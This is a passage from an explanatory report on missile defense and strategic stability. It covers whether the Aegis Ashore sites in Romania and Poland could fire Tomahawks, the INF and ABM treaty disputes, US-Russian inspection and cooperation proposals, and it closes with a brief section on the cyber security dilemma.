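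Even an imperfect shield could well deter a limited Russian strike. But Russia values that option, and Glaser and Fetter expected it to develop countermeasures partly to keep it. If a Russian leader attacked through the shield anyway, the attack would be much larger. Peters accepts this, and says there would then be almost no chance of a limited American response or a negotiated end. His shield would make nuclear war less likely in this scenario but worse if it came, and nobody can calculate whether the lower risk would outweigh the greater harm.

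In response to the fear of an American first strike, Peters writes that the United States could have carried one out against the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War and chose not to. This is good evidence that a government able to strike first will not necessarily do so. It would not have reassured Gromyko, who did not want Soviet survival to depend on Washington's conscience. Peters allows that in a world of three large nuclear powers, one that was sure of being able to retaliate and could also win by striking first might look highly threatening to the others. He suggests that weapons alone may not make such a world stable and that stability may require political action.

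## Could the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland fire cruise missiles?

The United States has two missile-defense bases in Europe, at Deveselu in southern Romania and Redzikowo in northern Poland. Each has 24 launch cells, which are upright tubes for firing missiles. On American warships, cells of the same design hold interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Russia says the bases could fire Tomahawks too. It has also complained that the bases' interceptors could stop its long-range missiles. Whether the first claim is right depends on what is inside the cells, while the second depends on geography.

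### The two sites

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. Aegis Ashore puts it on land, in a building that looks like the upper part of a destroyer. President Barack Obama chose it in September 2009, when he canceled George W. Bush's plan for ten much larger interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Obama's declared purpose was to protect NATO's European members from Iranian missiles.

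| | Deveselu | Redzikowo |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch cells** | 24 | 24 |
| **Planned interceptors** | SM-3 Block IB | SM-3 Block IB and the faster Block IIA |
| **In service** | May 2016 | July 2024, six years late |
| **Distance to Moscow** | About 1,600 km | About 1,300 km |

The Arms Control Association's *The European Phased Adaptive Approach at a Glance* attributes the initial delay in Poland to the contractor's performance.

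The location of the sites fits their declared purpose fairly well. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study by American and Russian scientists, tests this by tracing a hypothetical missile from Mashhad in eastern Iran to London, a flight of about 17 minutes. A radar in Turkey would track the missile for about two minutes early in the flight, and the radar at Redzikowo for about two minutes near the end. Guided by data from distant radars, Block IIA interceptors could defend nearly all of Europe. But Iran's missiles at the time could reach only three NATO members, Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey, so much of this protection was against missiles that Iran had not yet built.

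### Could the interceptors stop Russian missiles?

A Russian missile flying to Washington from Vypolzovo, a base northwest of Moscow, passes more than 800 kilometers north of Redzikowo. Defenders cannot predict its path until its engines stop, about three minutes after launch. By then it is about as close to Poland as it will get, and it is moving away at around 7 kilometers per second. An interceptor from Redzikowo would have to chase it. The site's radar could not track it because the radar's range is about 650 kilometers.

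The joint American and Russian study calculated how fast an interceptor would need to fly to reach this missile. The National Academy of Sciences reports that one launched from Redzikowo would need to be flying faster than 5.5 kilometers per second when its engines burned out. The usual estimate for the Block IIA is 4.5 kilometers per second. The calculation favors the interceptor, because it ignores decoys and assumes that an interceptor able to reach the missile might hit it. Bush's larger interceptors would have flown at 5.5 to 6 kilometers per second, so Russia had a better case against his plan than against Obama's.

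Dean Wilkening had already published a similar analysis in *Survival* in 2012. In a chapter for a 2013 Carnegie book, he reported that the analysis had found that SM-3 interceptors launched from in or around Europe could not stop Russian long-range missiles, whether fired from land or from submarines.

This conclusion depends on a speed that the United States has never published. Wilkening cites estimates of 2.67 to 3.5 kilometers per second for the older interceptors, and of a 45 to 60 percent increase for the Block IIA. Together, these imply a Block IIA speed of 3.9 to 5.6 kilometers per second. Only the very top of that range would be fast enough to change the conclusion, and the United States offered to let Russian experts measure the speed with their own equipment. The estimate of 4.5 kilometers per second is therefore probably good enough to settle the question for the two land sites.

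The best-known technical criticism of the European plan was about ships. In *Upsetting the Reset*, Butt and Postol (2011) simulated the Navy moving its Aegis ships from the Mediterranean to waters near the United States. A Russian warhead would then fly toward the interceptors instead of away from them. In their most demanding case, an early-warning radar in Britain detects the missile about 14 minutes before the interception. The interceptor needs about nine minutes to climb, which leaves five minutes for tracking. Interceptors with a speed of 4.5 kilometers per second, on ships off both coasts, could attempt to defend any target in the continental United States.

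Wilkening agreed that interceptors near the United States could in principle reach Russian warheads, and the Navy's 2020 test against a simple ICBM target later gave this some support. So he and his critics disagreed less than it might seem. The interceptors can threaten Russian missiles from some places, but not from Romania or Poland.

Butt and Postol also argued that Russian planners would judge the system by what its interceptors could reach, not by how often they would hit. American publicity encouraged such worst-case assumptions. A 2010 Pentagon presentation, for example, set the goal of being able "to negate any missile, in any phase, at any range, in any region". The system could also be upgraded, since the faster Block II interceptors were designed to fit the same launch cells as the Block I.

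For several years the dispute centered on this possible improvement. Russia objected particularly to the Block IIB, a more advanced interceptor planned for Redzikowo (RAND, 2015). According to a commentary in The Moscow Times (2012), the United States would deploy about 200 of them, which could destroy about 50 Russian warheads. The United States canceled the Block IIB in 2013, but Russia kept objecting.

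The Russian military's own statements were calmer. In December 2015 Sergey Karakayev, who commanded Russia's land-based missile forces, told reporters that American defenses could not stop a "massive" Russian attack. He did not address the case that worries planners most, a small Russian retaliation after an American first strike, but the two sites would not help the United States then either, because they cannot reach Russian missiles. In *Strengthening Strategic Stability with Russia*, Chivvis, Radin and colleagues found it hard to know whether Russian concerns about American weapons, including missile defenses, are as serious as Moscow claims or are partly a negotiating position.

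### One launcher for several missiles

The complaint about Tomahawks is harder to dismiss because both sites use a version of the Mk 41, the Navy's standard launcher. On a destroyer, the Mk 41 can hold interceptors in some cells and Tomahawks in others. Each missile arrives in a sealed canister that serves as both shipping container and launch tube. A crane lowers the canister into a cell, and the crew connects it to the ship's power and computers.

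The Tomahawk is a small, unmanned jet aircraft with a warhead. In the same Carnegie book, Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms-control analyst, writes that it can fly as low as ten meters above the surface and that the latest version has a range of up to 1,600 kilometers. Russian experts put the maximum at 2,400 kilometers. Moscow is within range of Redzikowo by either estimate, and is at about the limit of the missile's range from Deveselu by the lower one.

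Russia had made a similar complaint before Obama chose Aegis Ashore. Wilkening notes that Russian leaders feared the United States could turn the interceptors Bush planned to base in Poland into nuclear missiles aimed at Moscow.

### What the INF Treaty banned

In the 1980s the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles and a planned 464 ground-launched Tomahawks in Western Europe. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated both by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and they inspected each other's sites for another ten years.

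The treaty had two exemptions that made the later dispute possible. It exempted missiles at sea or on aircraft, so the Navy could keep its Tomahawks and the Mk 41 cells that fired them. It also exempted missiles that a country had developed and tested only to intercept objects above the ground. The United States could therefore legally base SM-3s in Romania and Tomahawks on destroyers, but basing Tomahawks in Romania would have violated the treaty.

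An empty Mk 41 cell on land was harder to classify. Under the INF Treaty, once a country had tested one launcher with a ground-launched cruise missile, every launcher of that type counted as tested. Firing Tomahawks from ships did not trigger the rule because those were sea-launched missiles. Whether the Romanian site broke the treaty depended on whether its launcher was a cruise missile launcher or only looked like one.

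In 2017 the State Department argued that the Aegis Ashore launcher could not fire cruise missiles. It said the launcher shared some structural parts with the one used on ships but was a different system, without the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed for Tomahawks. It also said that the United States had never tested the launcher with a cruise missile, and that American agreements with Romania and Poland committed the sites to defense.

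Russian officials answered that nobody outside the base could see these differences. The cells have the same hatches whatever is inside them, and satellite images cannot show which software is installed. Butt's co-author, Theodore Postol, made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, saying that the canisters and their connections were standard, so the Navy could bring in Tomahawks along with the electronics and software to fire them.

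Each side was partly right. The treaty banned cruise missile launchers, not everything that could be converted into one, and there was no public evidence that the United States had put a Tomahawk in Romania or prepared the site to fire one. But dozens of Navy ships already carried what the State Department said the site lacked. The State Department's list was therefore good evidence of what the site could do at the time, but much weaker evidence of what it could do after some months of work.

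### The end of the treaty

Russia pressed its complaint about the Mk 41 most strongly while it was accused of a violation itself. In 2014 the United States charged Russia with testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and responded with a list of alleged American violations, including the launchers planned for Romania and Poland. The timing suggests that the complaint helped Russia deflect the accusation, though the complaint could still be valid.

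In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729's launcher and canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometers, just under the limit. American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not show how far the missile flew. This was a fair objection, and Russia made much the same one about the sites in Romania and Poland, that looking at the outside of a weapon may not reveal what it can do.

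President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian missile, and his administration also pointed to China, which was not a party to the treaty and had built many missiles with the banned ranges. The withdrawal took effect on August 2, 2019.

### The test of August 2019

Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a version of the Tomahawk from a trailer-mounted Mk 41 cell on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometers and hit its target.

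Vladimir Putin took this as proof of Russia's claims. On August 21 he said the United States could now fire such missiles from Romania and Poland just by changing the software, and might not even tell its European allies. The Pentagon acknowledged using a Mk 41 launcher but said the system it tested was not the one at the European sites.

The test showed that a Mk 41 cell can fire a Tomahawk from land, and that the United States could arrange this quickly. It took place sixteen days after the treaty ended. Planning had started before then, so the work took longer than sixteen days, but clearly not years. The test also weakened one part of the State Department's case, that the United States had never fired such a missile from its land launcher. If the treaty had still been in force, Russia could have argued that every land-based Mk 41 now counted as a cruise-missile launcher.

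The California test did not prove that Deveselu could fire a Tomahawk that August, because the engineers had supplied the equipment that Washington said was missing in Romania. Most likely, the sites could not fire cruise missiles then and cannot as they stand now, but the United States could probably convert them. It would need to bring in missiles, control equipment, software and trained crews. It would also need either the consent of the Romanian or Polish government or a way to hide the work from people who live and serve beside it.

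### What would 48 Tomahawks add?

Even if the United States filled every cell with Tomahawks, the two sites would hold only 48. Four American submarines, which can hide at sea, were converted to carry up to 154 each. Each Tomahawk at the sites would also take the place of an interceptor, weakening their missile defense.

Tomahawks are also slow. At about 880 kilometers per hour, one would take about an hour and a half to fly from Redzikowo to Moscow and an hour and a quarter to reach the missile base at Vypolzovo, while a ballistic missile would take minutes. But a slow attack can still succeed if the victim does not notice it, and Miasnikov points out that a missile flying so low is difficult to detect in time.

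Russia's fear of cruise missiles is older and better founded than its fear of these two bases. According to Miasnikov, the most dangerous future scenario for Russia would be an American attempt to destroy its nuclear forces with accurate conventional weapons. Such an attack could look attractive because it would not cause the environmental devastation of a large nuclear strike. Russian experts saw long-range cruise missiles as the main threat in such an attack, though they agreed that the United States could not yet carry one out. Russia had also become more exposed, because air-defense missiles covered about 95 percent of Soviet strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s but less than 40 percent of Russia's in 2005.

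A planner who takes this scenario seriously will count every possible launcher near the border, and a base with hidden Tomahawks would combine counterforce weapons with missile defense. But 48 missiles at two well-known sites would be a small part of such an attack. Russia has more reason to worry about the thousands of Tomahawks that the United States can fire from the sea.

### The offer of an inspection

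In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Moscow sent Washington a list of security demands. The Spanish newspaper *El País* obtained the confidential American reply and published it on February 2, 2022. The Washington Times (2022) reported that a Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, denied leaking the text but appeared to confirm that it was genuine.

On the Mk 41, the United States said in the reply that it was willing to discuss "a transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland, according to WISH-TV's *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement*. In return, Russia would have to offer similar transparency at two Russian bases for ground-launched missiles that the United States would choose. The United States would also have to consult its NATO allies, particularly Romania and Poland.

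This was a change, because the United States had previously refused Russian inspections of the launchers, according to Watching America's *The Spanish Leak* (2022). Putin had proposed a similar arrangement in October 2020, which would have traded visits to the Aegis Ashore sites for visits to Russian bases in Kaliningrad, to confirm that no 9M729 missiles were there. NATO had dismissed that as inadequate because it would not have removed the 9M729s elsewhere in Russia.

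The leaked text did not describe how the mechanism would work. In a commentary, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2022) thought it would most likely mean inspections. With only 24 cells at each site, inspectors could ask to see inside all of them, which would be much more reliable than checking a sample. If 4 of the 24 cells held Tomahawks and the inspectors opened 6 at random, they would miss all four 29 percent of the time.

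The inspectors could check for Tomahawks without learning the interceptor's secrets. They could compare a canister's markings, size and weight with those of a Tomahawk canister they had seen before, or look at the nose of the missile through an opened hatch. They could also check the control room and storage buildings for Tomahawk equipment, but Tomahawk software would be much harder to find than a missile, and the United States would not let Russians search its software.

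An inspection that found no Tomahawks would show only that there were none that day. The Navy could load them afterwards, and a crane could probably refill all 24 cells within days. This would be riskier with repeated visits at short notice, seals on the hatches, or cameras that Russia could check remotely. None of these would stop a government that had decided to break the arrangement openly in a crisis. They would give Russia days or weeks of warning, whereas the ABM Treaty's rule on radars had given years.

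The American side of the bargain had the same weakness. Russia's ground-launched missiles are mounted on trucks, so Russia could drive them away before inspectors arrived, while the cells in Romania and Poland cannot move. Inspections also could not have settled the complaint about interceptors, because inspectors would have found exactly the missiles that Washington said were there.

The offer still had value for both sides. It would have tested a specific charge that Putin had repeated for years, and if the charge was false, the United States would have given up little militarily. But the Kremlin would not comment on the leaked text, and Russia's main demands were about NATO's expansion and forces, not launch cells. Three weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the two governments never worked out the details.

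### Threats against the sites

Russia began threatening the bases before they were built. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, said Russia might attack missile-defense sites in Europe preemptively if the situation worsened. In May 2016, two weeks after Deveselu opened, Putin warned that Romanians would learn what it meant to be in the crosshairs, and said Poland would be next. In November 2024, soon after the formal opening at Redzikowo, the Russian foreign ministry said the base had long been a priority target.

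Some recent threats are less authoritative than they sound. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported that Russia would destroy Deveselu within five minutes if the base became a threat. Its source was Oleg Ivannikov, a retired lieutenant colonel who does not speak for the government.

Russia could hit either base. Redzikowo is only a little over 200 kilometers from the city of Kaliningrad, where Russia has short-range ballistic missiles. SM-3 interceptors work only above the atmosphere, and both those missiles and cruise missiles fly too low for them to hit. In a crisis, a Russian commander who thought the cells held Tomahawks would have a reason to strike before anyone could fire them. Such a strike would be an attack on NATO and could start the larger war that both sides wanted to avoid. Because a false belief about the cells would be enough to create this danger,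 the United States and the host countries have their own reason to want inspections.

The legal limits no longer apply to either side. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did so first. It dropped this promise on August 4, 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. One of the weapons it objected to was Typhon, a trailer-mounted US Army launcher that fires Tomahawks from cells based on the Mk 41. The Army had sent Typhon to the Philippines in April 2024.

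Typhon supports each side's view of the European sites. It shows that adapting the Mk 41 to fire Tomahawks from land was practical and that the United States wanted to do it, as Russia had suspected. But because the US Army can move its Tomahawks on trailers, it has little reason to hide them in a fixed base that Russia has been watching for years.

Russia had its own new missile of the formerly banned range, the Oreshnik, which it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. In December 2025 it announced that Oreshniks had entered service in Belarus, which borders Poland. An inspection deal like the one in the leaked document would now have to cover these weapons as well, most of which are mobile.

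## What can a state do to show that its missile defense is only a defense?

Inspecting the launch cells at Deveselu could not have settled fears about the interceptors themselves. A government that wants to calm such fears can limit what its defense can do or give the rival better information about it. It can also arrange to lose something if it later uses the defense against the rival. Washington and Moscow have discussed measures of all three kinds, but few of their agreements lasted or even took effect.

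### Limits on what the shield can do

The simplest limit is a cap on interceptors, like the ABM Treaty's. Pifer (2012), in *Missile Defense in Europe*, sketched a modern version that would limit each side to 100 to 125 interceptors with speeds of 5 kilometers per second or more for ten years. That left room for everything the United States then planned, including 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia had about 1,425 warheads on its long-range missiles and could easily have overwhelmed a defense of that size.

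*Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed a much smaller midcourse defense, with about 20 interceptors, to limit the reaction in Moscow and Beijing. A low cap reassures rivals more, but the state may need more interceptors than the cap allows if North Korea builds more missiles. Glaser and Fetter suggested that the cap could start at the number needed against small states' arsenals and rise only if those arsenals grew faster than expected. This would have done little to reassure China, because a larger defense could also stop Chinese missiles.

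A cap on interceptors does not by itself prevent breakout, which is why the ABM Treaty also restricted large radars. Glaser and Fetter considered limiting the sensors of a modern missile defense. If the system relied on only a few sensors, Russia could expect to defeat it by attacking them, however many interceptors the United States built. But Glaser and Fetter expected the United States to refuse such limits, because a missile defense needs good sensors to tell warheads from decoys.

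A state can also limit its missile defense by choosing where to put the interceptors. A boost-phase interceptor stationed near North Korea, on land or at sea, cannot reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Glaser and Fetter considered this the least provocative kind of missile defense. Interceptors in orbit can reach those missiles, and banning such interceptors removes that threat in a way that a promise about their purpose cannot.

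The United States has never deployed a boost-phase system of this kind, and doing so would not have removed all of Russia's worries. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to fear that any American missile defense would build momentum for more, so they wanted the United States to promise not to add a midcourse layer. Russia could help by providing bases near some of the small states, but it would then control whether the United States could use the system.

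### Cutting the owner's own counterforce

Glaser and Fetter thought the most serious problem was the vulnerability of Russia's missiles, which no limit on interceptors would change. They proposed a way to calculate how many deployed warheads an interceptor really offsets:

warheads offset = chance that the interceptor destroys its target ÷ share of warheads that survive a first strike

If an interceptor works half the time and only 10 percent of Russia's warheads survive a first strike, each interceptor offsets five deployed warheads, so 100 interceptors offset 500. If half the warheads survive, 100 interceptors offset only 100. By this measure, raising the survival rate from 10 to 50 percent would reassure Moscow as much as removing 80 of the 100 interceptors.

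The United States could do part of this without a treaty. Glaser and Fetter suggested replacing high-yield warheads with weaker ones, which are less able to destroy silos, and keeping fewer missiles ready to launch at short notice. They also suggested letting Russia put several warheads on each mobile missile, which START II prohibited, so that it could afford a force that would survive a first strike. Reagan's offer at Reykjavik to eliminate ballistic missiles was a far more drastic measure of the same kind.

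This approach deals with the cause of the first-strike fear, but the United States would have to give up some of the accurate weapons its planners want for deterrence and for limiting damage in a war. It would be doing so to make a shield against North Korea acceptable. A rival would also have to consider how quickly the United States could reverse the change. Crews can put missiles back on alert much faster than factories can build new warheads.

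### The 1997 agreements

The ABM Treaty limited defenses against "strategic" missiles but did not say exactly which ones those were. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains why this became a problem. In 1972 the two sides counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers, so a defense against it might be illegal by the 1972 standard, even if that defense could do little against an ICBM.

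Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had made such defenses a priority for the United States. In November 1993 American negotiators proposed that a defense count as strategic only if it had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while ICBMs reached at least 7.

Russia wanted to limit what an interceptor could do, even if no one had tested that capability. It proposed a maximum interceptor speed of 3 kilometers per second, along with limits on radars and on the number and location of interceptors, but the United States refused. The speed limit would have allowed THAAD, an Army system whose interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, but not the Navy's planned interceptors, which would fly at 4 to 4.8.

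The agreements that the two governments signed in New York in September 1997 divided interceptors into a slower group and a faster group. The Federation of American Scientists (1997) published the text for the slower group, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, has the text for the faster one.

| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **Interceptor speed** | Up to 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
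| **Target speed in tests** | Up to 5 km per second | Up to 5 km per second |
| **Target range in tests** | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| **Does the system comply with the ABM Treaty?** | Yes, if tests stay within these limits | Each government decides for itself |

The two sides also agreed not to put the faster interceptors in space, and to exchange detailed information about their plans every year.

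These figures set a clear limit, but it did not cover the systems that worried Russia most. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, concluded that the agreements did not resolve the hardest questions, which were about faster interceptors and sensors in space. When Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin settled the outline at Helsinki in March 1997, they got past the dispute partly by declaring that neither side planned to test a faster interceptor against a ballistic missile before April 1999, according to GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). That declaration covered only about two years, so it could not reassure anyone worried about what the other side might do later.

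Speed limits on test targets also restrict only what a state has demonstrated, and its interceptors may be capable of more. An interceptor that has destroyed a target moving at 5 kilometers per second may be able to hit a faster one, especially with guidance from better sensors. The limits still had some value, because few commanders would rely on an ICBM defense that had never been tested against anything like an ICBM. The Navy's 2020 test against an imitation ICBM was the kind of test the agreements were meant to prevent.

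Letting each government judge its own systems was another weakness, as THAAD had already shown. According to Podvig, a 1993 Pentagon review found that testing THAAD would break the ABM Treaty. In January 1995, with the talks stalled, the United States declared that THAAD complied, and it began testing three months later. Podvig thinks Russia could have complained formally if it had not been negotiating over the question. Instead, Russian officials could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

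The agreements never took effect. Russia's parliament made START II conditional on them, many Republicans in Congress opposed them, and Clinton left office without sending them to the Senate. The United States then withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which they were supposed to clarify.

### The joint shield of 1992

A state can go further than sharing information and operate the defense jointly with its rival, which would make it harder to use the defense to support a first strike. The idea had its best chance just after the Cold War. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the United Nations Security Council that Russia was ready to build and jointly operate a global defense "instead of the SDI system". On June 17 he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to start work on a Global Protection System against limited attacks.

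The plan seemed to conflict with the ABM Treaty's ban on territorial defenses. *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev 1992), a Heritage Foundation paper, reports that a senior Russian diplomat argued that the treaty restricted only national defenses, not international ones. Savelyev called this argument dishonest and wanted both countries to replace the treaty with an agreement to keep each other informed about their programs, without strict limits. Such an agreement would have worked well between friends, but a Russian government that later distrusted Washington would have had no strict limits to rely on.

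In September 1992 the Americans proposed removing most of the ABM Treaty's restrictions and allowing defenses in space after ten years. Podvig notes that the proposal contained nothing about cooperation. Russian arms companies had hoped for American contracts, but he thinks the United States was never really interested in their technology and that neither government was ready for the bureaucratic work. Clinton then dropped the American program that the joint system would have drawn on, so the experiment ended before anyone could learn whether two former enemies could run a missile defense together.

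### The NATO-Russia talks

Later attempts focused on sharing warnings of missile launches. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a center to exchange data on launches around the world, but they never opened it. In 2007 Putin offered data from two radars that could cover Iran, one in southern Russia and one in Azerbaijan. The Americans wanted to add the radars to their planned defenses in Europe, while Putin wanted the radars to replace part of those defenses.

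At their Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO and Russia agreed to explore cooperation on missile defense. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed dividing Europe into sectors, with Russia shooting down missiles that crossed its sector toward NATO countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), this would supposedly have given Moscow "red button" rights. NATO rejected the plan because it would have made some members depend on Russia for their defense. "We cannot outsource our collective defense obligations," said NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen (quoted in Collina, *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls*).

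Defense officials came closer to agreeing on a looser arrangement. Russian and NATO officers would jointly staff two centers. One would combine both sides' radar and satellite data into a single picture of launches from the Middle East, and the other would plan responses and exchange information about each side's defenses. Each side would decide for itself when to fire, since missiles fly too fast to allow consultation.

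This would have helped NATO, because the Russian-operated radars could probably detect an Iranian missile earlier than the American radar in Turkey could. It would have done less to ease Russia's main worry, because data on Iranian launches does not show whether an interceptor can hit a Russian missile. The center planned in 1998 would have covered launches everywhere, so it would have been more useful for preventing a Russian response to a false alarm.

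Cooperation also had opponents in Washington. In April 2011, 39 Republican senators asked President Obama to promise in writing not to give Russia early-warning or tracking data.

### A promise in law

In spring 2011 Russia began demanding a legal guarantee that American defenses in Europe would not be directed against its strategic missiles. A guarantee alone would mean little, because an interceptor has no fixed target until its crew fires it. But Russia also wanted "objective criteria", meaning limits on the number, speed and location of interceptors. Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defense minister, suggested a top speed of 3.5 kilometers per second and a maximum of 100 to 300 interceptors. That speed limit would have excluded the Block IIA interceptors planned for Poland.

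Obama's officials offered a written political assurance, signed at the highest level, instead of a legal commitment. Russian officials said only a legal commitment would bind a later, more hostile administration. But the ABM Treaty had been a legal commitment too, and Bush had withdrawn from it with six months' notice. A treaty can still change a government's incentives, because leaving it publicly warns the rival and gives it a justification for responding.

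Any treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Pifer thought the Senate would reject even a treaty that barred the United States only from things it did not intend to do. Moscow understood this, so its demand was also a convenient way to delay a decision until after the 2012 American election.

Glaser and Fetter had proposed a different incentive, a single cap on each country's combined total of warheads and interceptors. Under a cap of 2,000, for example, the United States could keep only 1,750 warheads if it had 250 interceptors, while Russia could have 2,000 warheads if it had no interceptors. The United States would have to give up a warhead for each interceptor it added. The arrangement works best with large arsenals. If the United States had 200 warheads and 200 interceptors against 400 Russian warheads, each side would probably think the other had the advantage,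 because the balance would depend heavily on how well the interceptors worked.

To discourage the United States from suddenly exceeding such a cap, Glaser and Fetter considered letting Russia store extra warheads that it could quickly put back on its missiles. But thieves might steal the stored warheads, and Americans would worry that Russia could suddenly expand its deployed arsenal. Letting Russians monitor interceptor production would avoid both problems.

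For Europe, Pifer suggested a simpler step: Washington could say that it might delay the fourth phase of Obama's plan if Iran made no significant progress toward an ICBM. That phase, due in 2020, would have put the fast Block IIB interceptor in Poland to stop long-range Iranian missiles. By Glaser's reasoning, such an offer would be good evidence of motive, because a government that wanted the interceptor for use against Russia would not want its deployment to depend on Iran. But Obama had told the Senate in December 2010 that he planned to deploy all four phases.

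### The cancellation of March 2013

On March 15, 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel canceled the plan's fourth phase. Russian officials had complained about that phase more than about any other part of the plan, so the decision was a rare chance to see how Russia would respond when the United States removed something Russia said it feared. Three days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told a newspaper that "this is not a concession to Russia" and that Russia's objections remained, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia sees 'no concession' in US missile defence move* (2013).

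One explanation is that Russia feared breakout. The cancelled Block IIB had existed only on paper, and the United States still planned to build a base in Poland whose launch cells could take improved interceptors. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, had asked in 2012 whether anyone believed the Americans would stop developing their technology after 2020. Hagel also announced that Alaska would get 14 more interceptors of an existing type that was fast enough to reach ICBMs.

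Russia may also have distrusted the cancellation because a later president could restart the program. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Shifts Gears on Missile Defense* reports that American officials denied that Russian objections had influenced them. They said funding cuts had delayed the interceptor to at least 2022 and the money would do more good in Alaska. The cancellation therefore gave Moscow little evidence of how Washington would treat its concerns in future. It also did not surprise Russia's defense ministry, where an official said Russian experts had predicted a year earlier that the Americans might drop the phase, according to Interfax's *Changes in U.S. plans for Europe-based missile defense system* (2013).

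The remaining possibility is that the objection was mostly political. Pifer lists several motives unrelated to intercepting missiles: Moscow opposed American bases in countries that had joined NATO since 1999, it hoped to divide the alliance, and its generals could use the dispute to ask for money. Yuri Solomonov, the chief designer of Russia's newest strategic missiles, had told Putin in February 2012 that the European shield was an "absolutely far-fetched threat". A month after the cancellation, Rogozin himself said that Russia had solved the problem of getting past the American shield and that the shield posed no military threat. But a week later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov was still asking for "clear-cut guarantees", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Talks Resume*.

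Russian officials' statements are consistent with a fear that the shield would grow, since they could believe it was harmless at the time and still want limits on future versions. That fear explains their choice of complaints less well. Pifer noticed that they had said little about the 30 interceptors in Alaska and California, which were already fast enough to reach ICBMs, and much more about slower ones planned for Poland. Politics was therefore likely a large part of the objection, though probably not all of it.

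An offer of binding limits would have been a better test of Russia's motives. Russia would have had good reason to accept if it was worried about the system's growth, but would have found another objection if it mainly wanted the Americans out of Poland. Obama could not make the offer because of the Senate. The cancellation did help restart senior-level talks that had broken down almost two years earlier, but they had produced no agreement by the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

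### When openness makes matters worse

The United States also tried to persuade Russia by sharing information. Its experts briefed the Russian military on why interceptors in Poland could not catch Russian missiles, and in 2011 the head of the Missile Defense Agency offered to let Russians measure the speed of SM-3 interceptors during tests. The briefings did not persuade the Russians. Explaining why interceptors could not reach the missiles from Poland also showed where they would have to be to reach them, and the Russians raised the possibility of interceptors on ships in the Baltic, Barents and Norwegian Seas.

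Moscow considered the offer to watch a test inadequate and rejected it, according to the European Leadership Network's *Protecting NATO through missile defence cooperation*. Measuring one interceptor would not have shown how many the United States would build, where it would put them, or how fast the next version would be. To address this, Pifer proposed a yearly declaration of current numbers and those planned for the next ten years, with advance notice of any change. The notice period could match the time it takes to build each item, which is years for a ship.

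Openness of this kind reassures a rival only if the facts are reassuring. The Block IIA was probably too slow to catch a Russian missile from Poland. But the Block IIB was supposed to reach 5.5 kilometers per second, according to Sankaran's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, and the joint American and Russian study put the threshold at about that speed. If the United States had built it and let Russians measure it, an honest test might have confirmed their fears. Likewise, a yearly declaration in 2012 would have shown that the Navy planned to increase its missile-defense ships from 23 to 43 by 2020.

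Information can also help an attacker. The European Leadership Network proposed giving Russia telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends back during a test, along with details of the interceptor's warhead. It accepted that this might help Russia get past the shield. That risk is reasonable if the shield is not meant for Russia, and Pifer pointed out that Russia could probably observe many tests anyway, because they take place over international waters. The greater risk is that the information reaches Iran or North Korea. The most convincing way to reassure Russia would be to show how decoys defeat the shield, but a small state could use the same decoys.

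China was harder to reassure with facts, because the shield planned in 2001 might have stopped all of China's missiles. Glaser and Fetter therefore recommended that American leaders say publicly that they understood why China would build enough missiles to overwhelm the shield, and did not consider this a sign of hostility. Such a statement would cost no money and reveal no secrets. But the two doubted the United States could keep to this policy for the two decades it might take, since Americans who favored a tougher approach could point to each new Chinese missile as evidence of bad intentions.

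## Can AI cyber defense be read as preparation for attack?

A government can watch a rival's missile bases by satellite, but to learn whether the rival is preparing a cyberattack, it usually has to break into the rival's computers. A review in Lawfare argued that this worsens the security dilemma, because intruding into other states' networks is a good way to stop intrusions into one's own.

Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a serious cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants even the option of one has to break in early. States also break in for defensive reasons, to find out what their rivals are planning. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether it is preparing an attack or spying for defense, and either could do the state harm. Defensive spying gives an intruder at least as much access as attackers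 needed to wipe computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony. A roundtable of scholars published by ISSF adds that espionage software can easily be used for attack.

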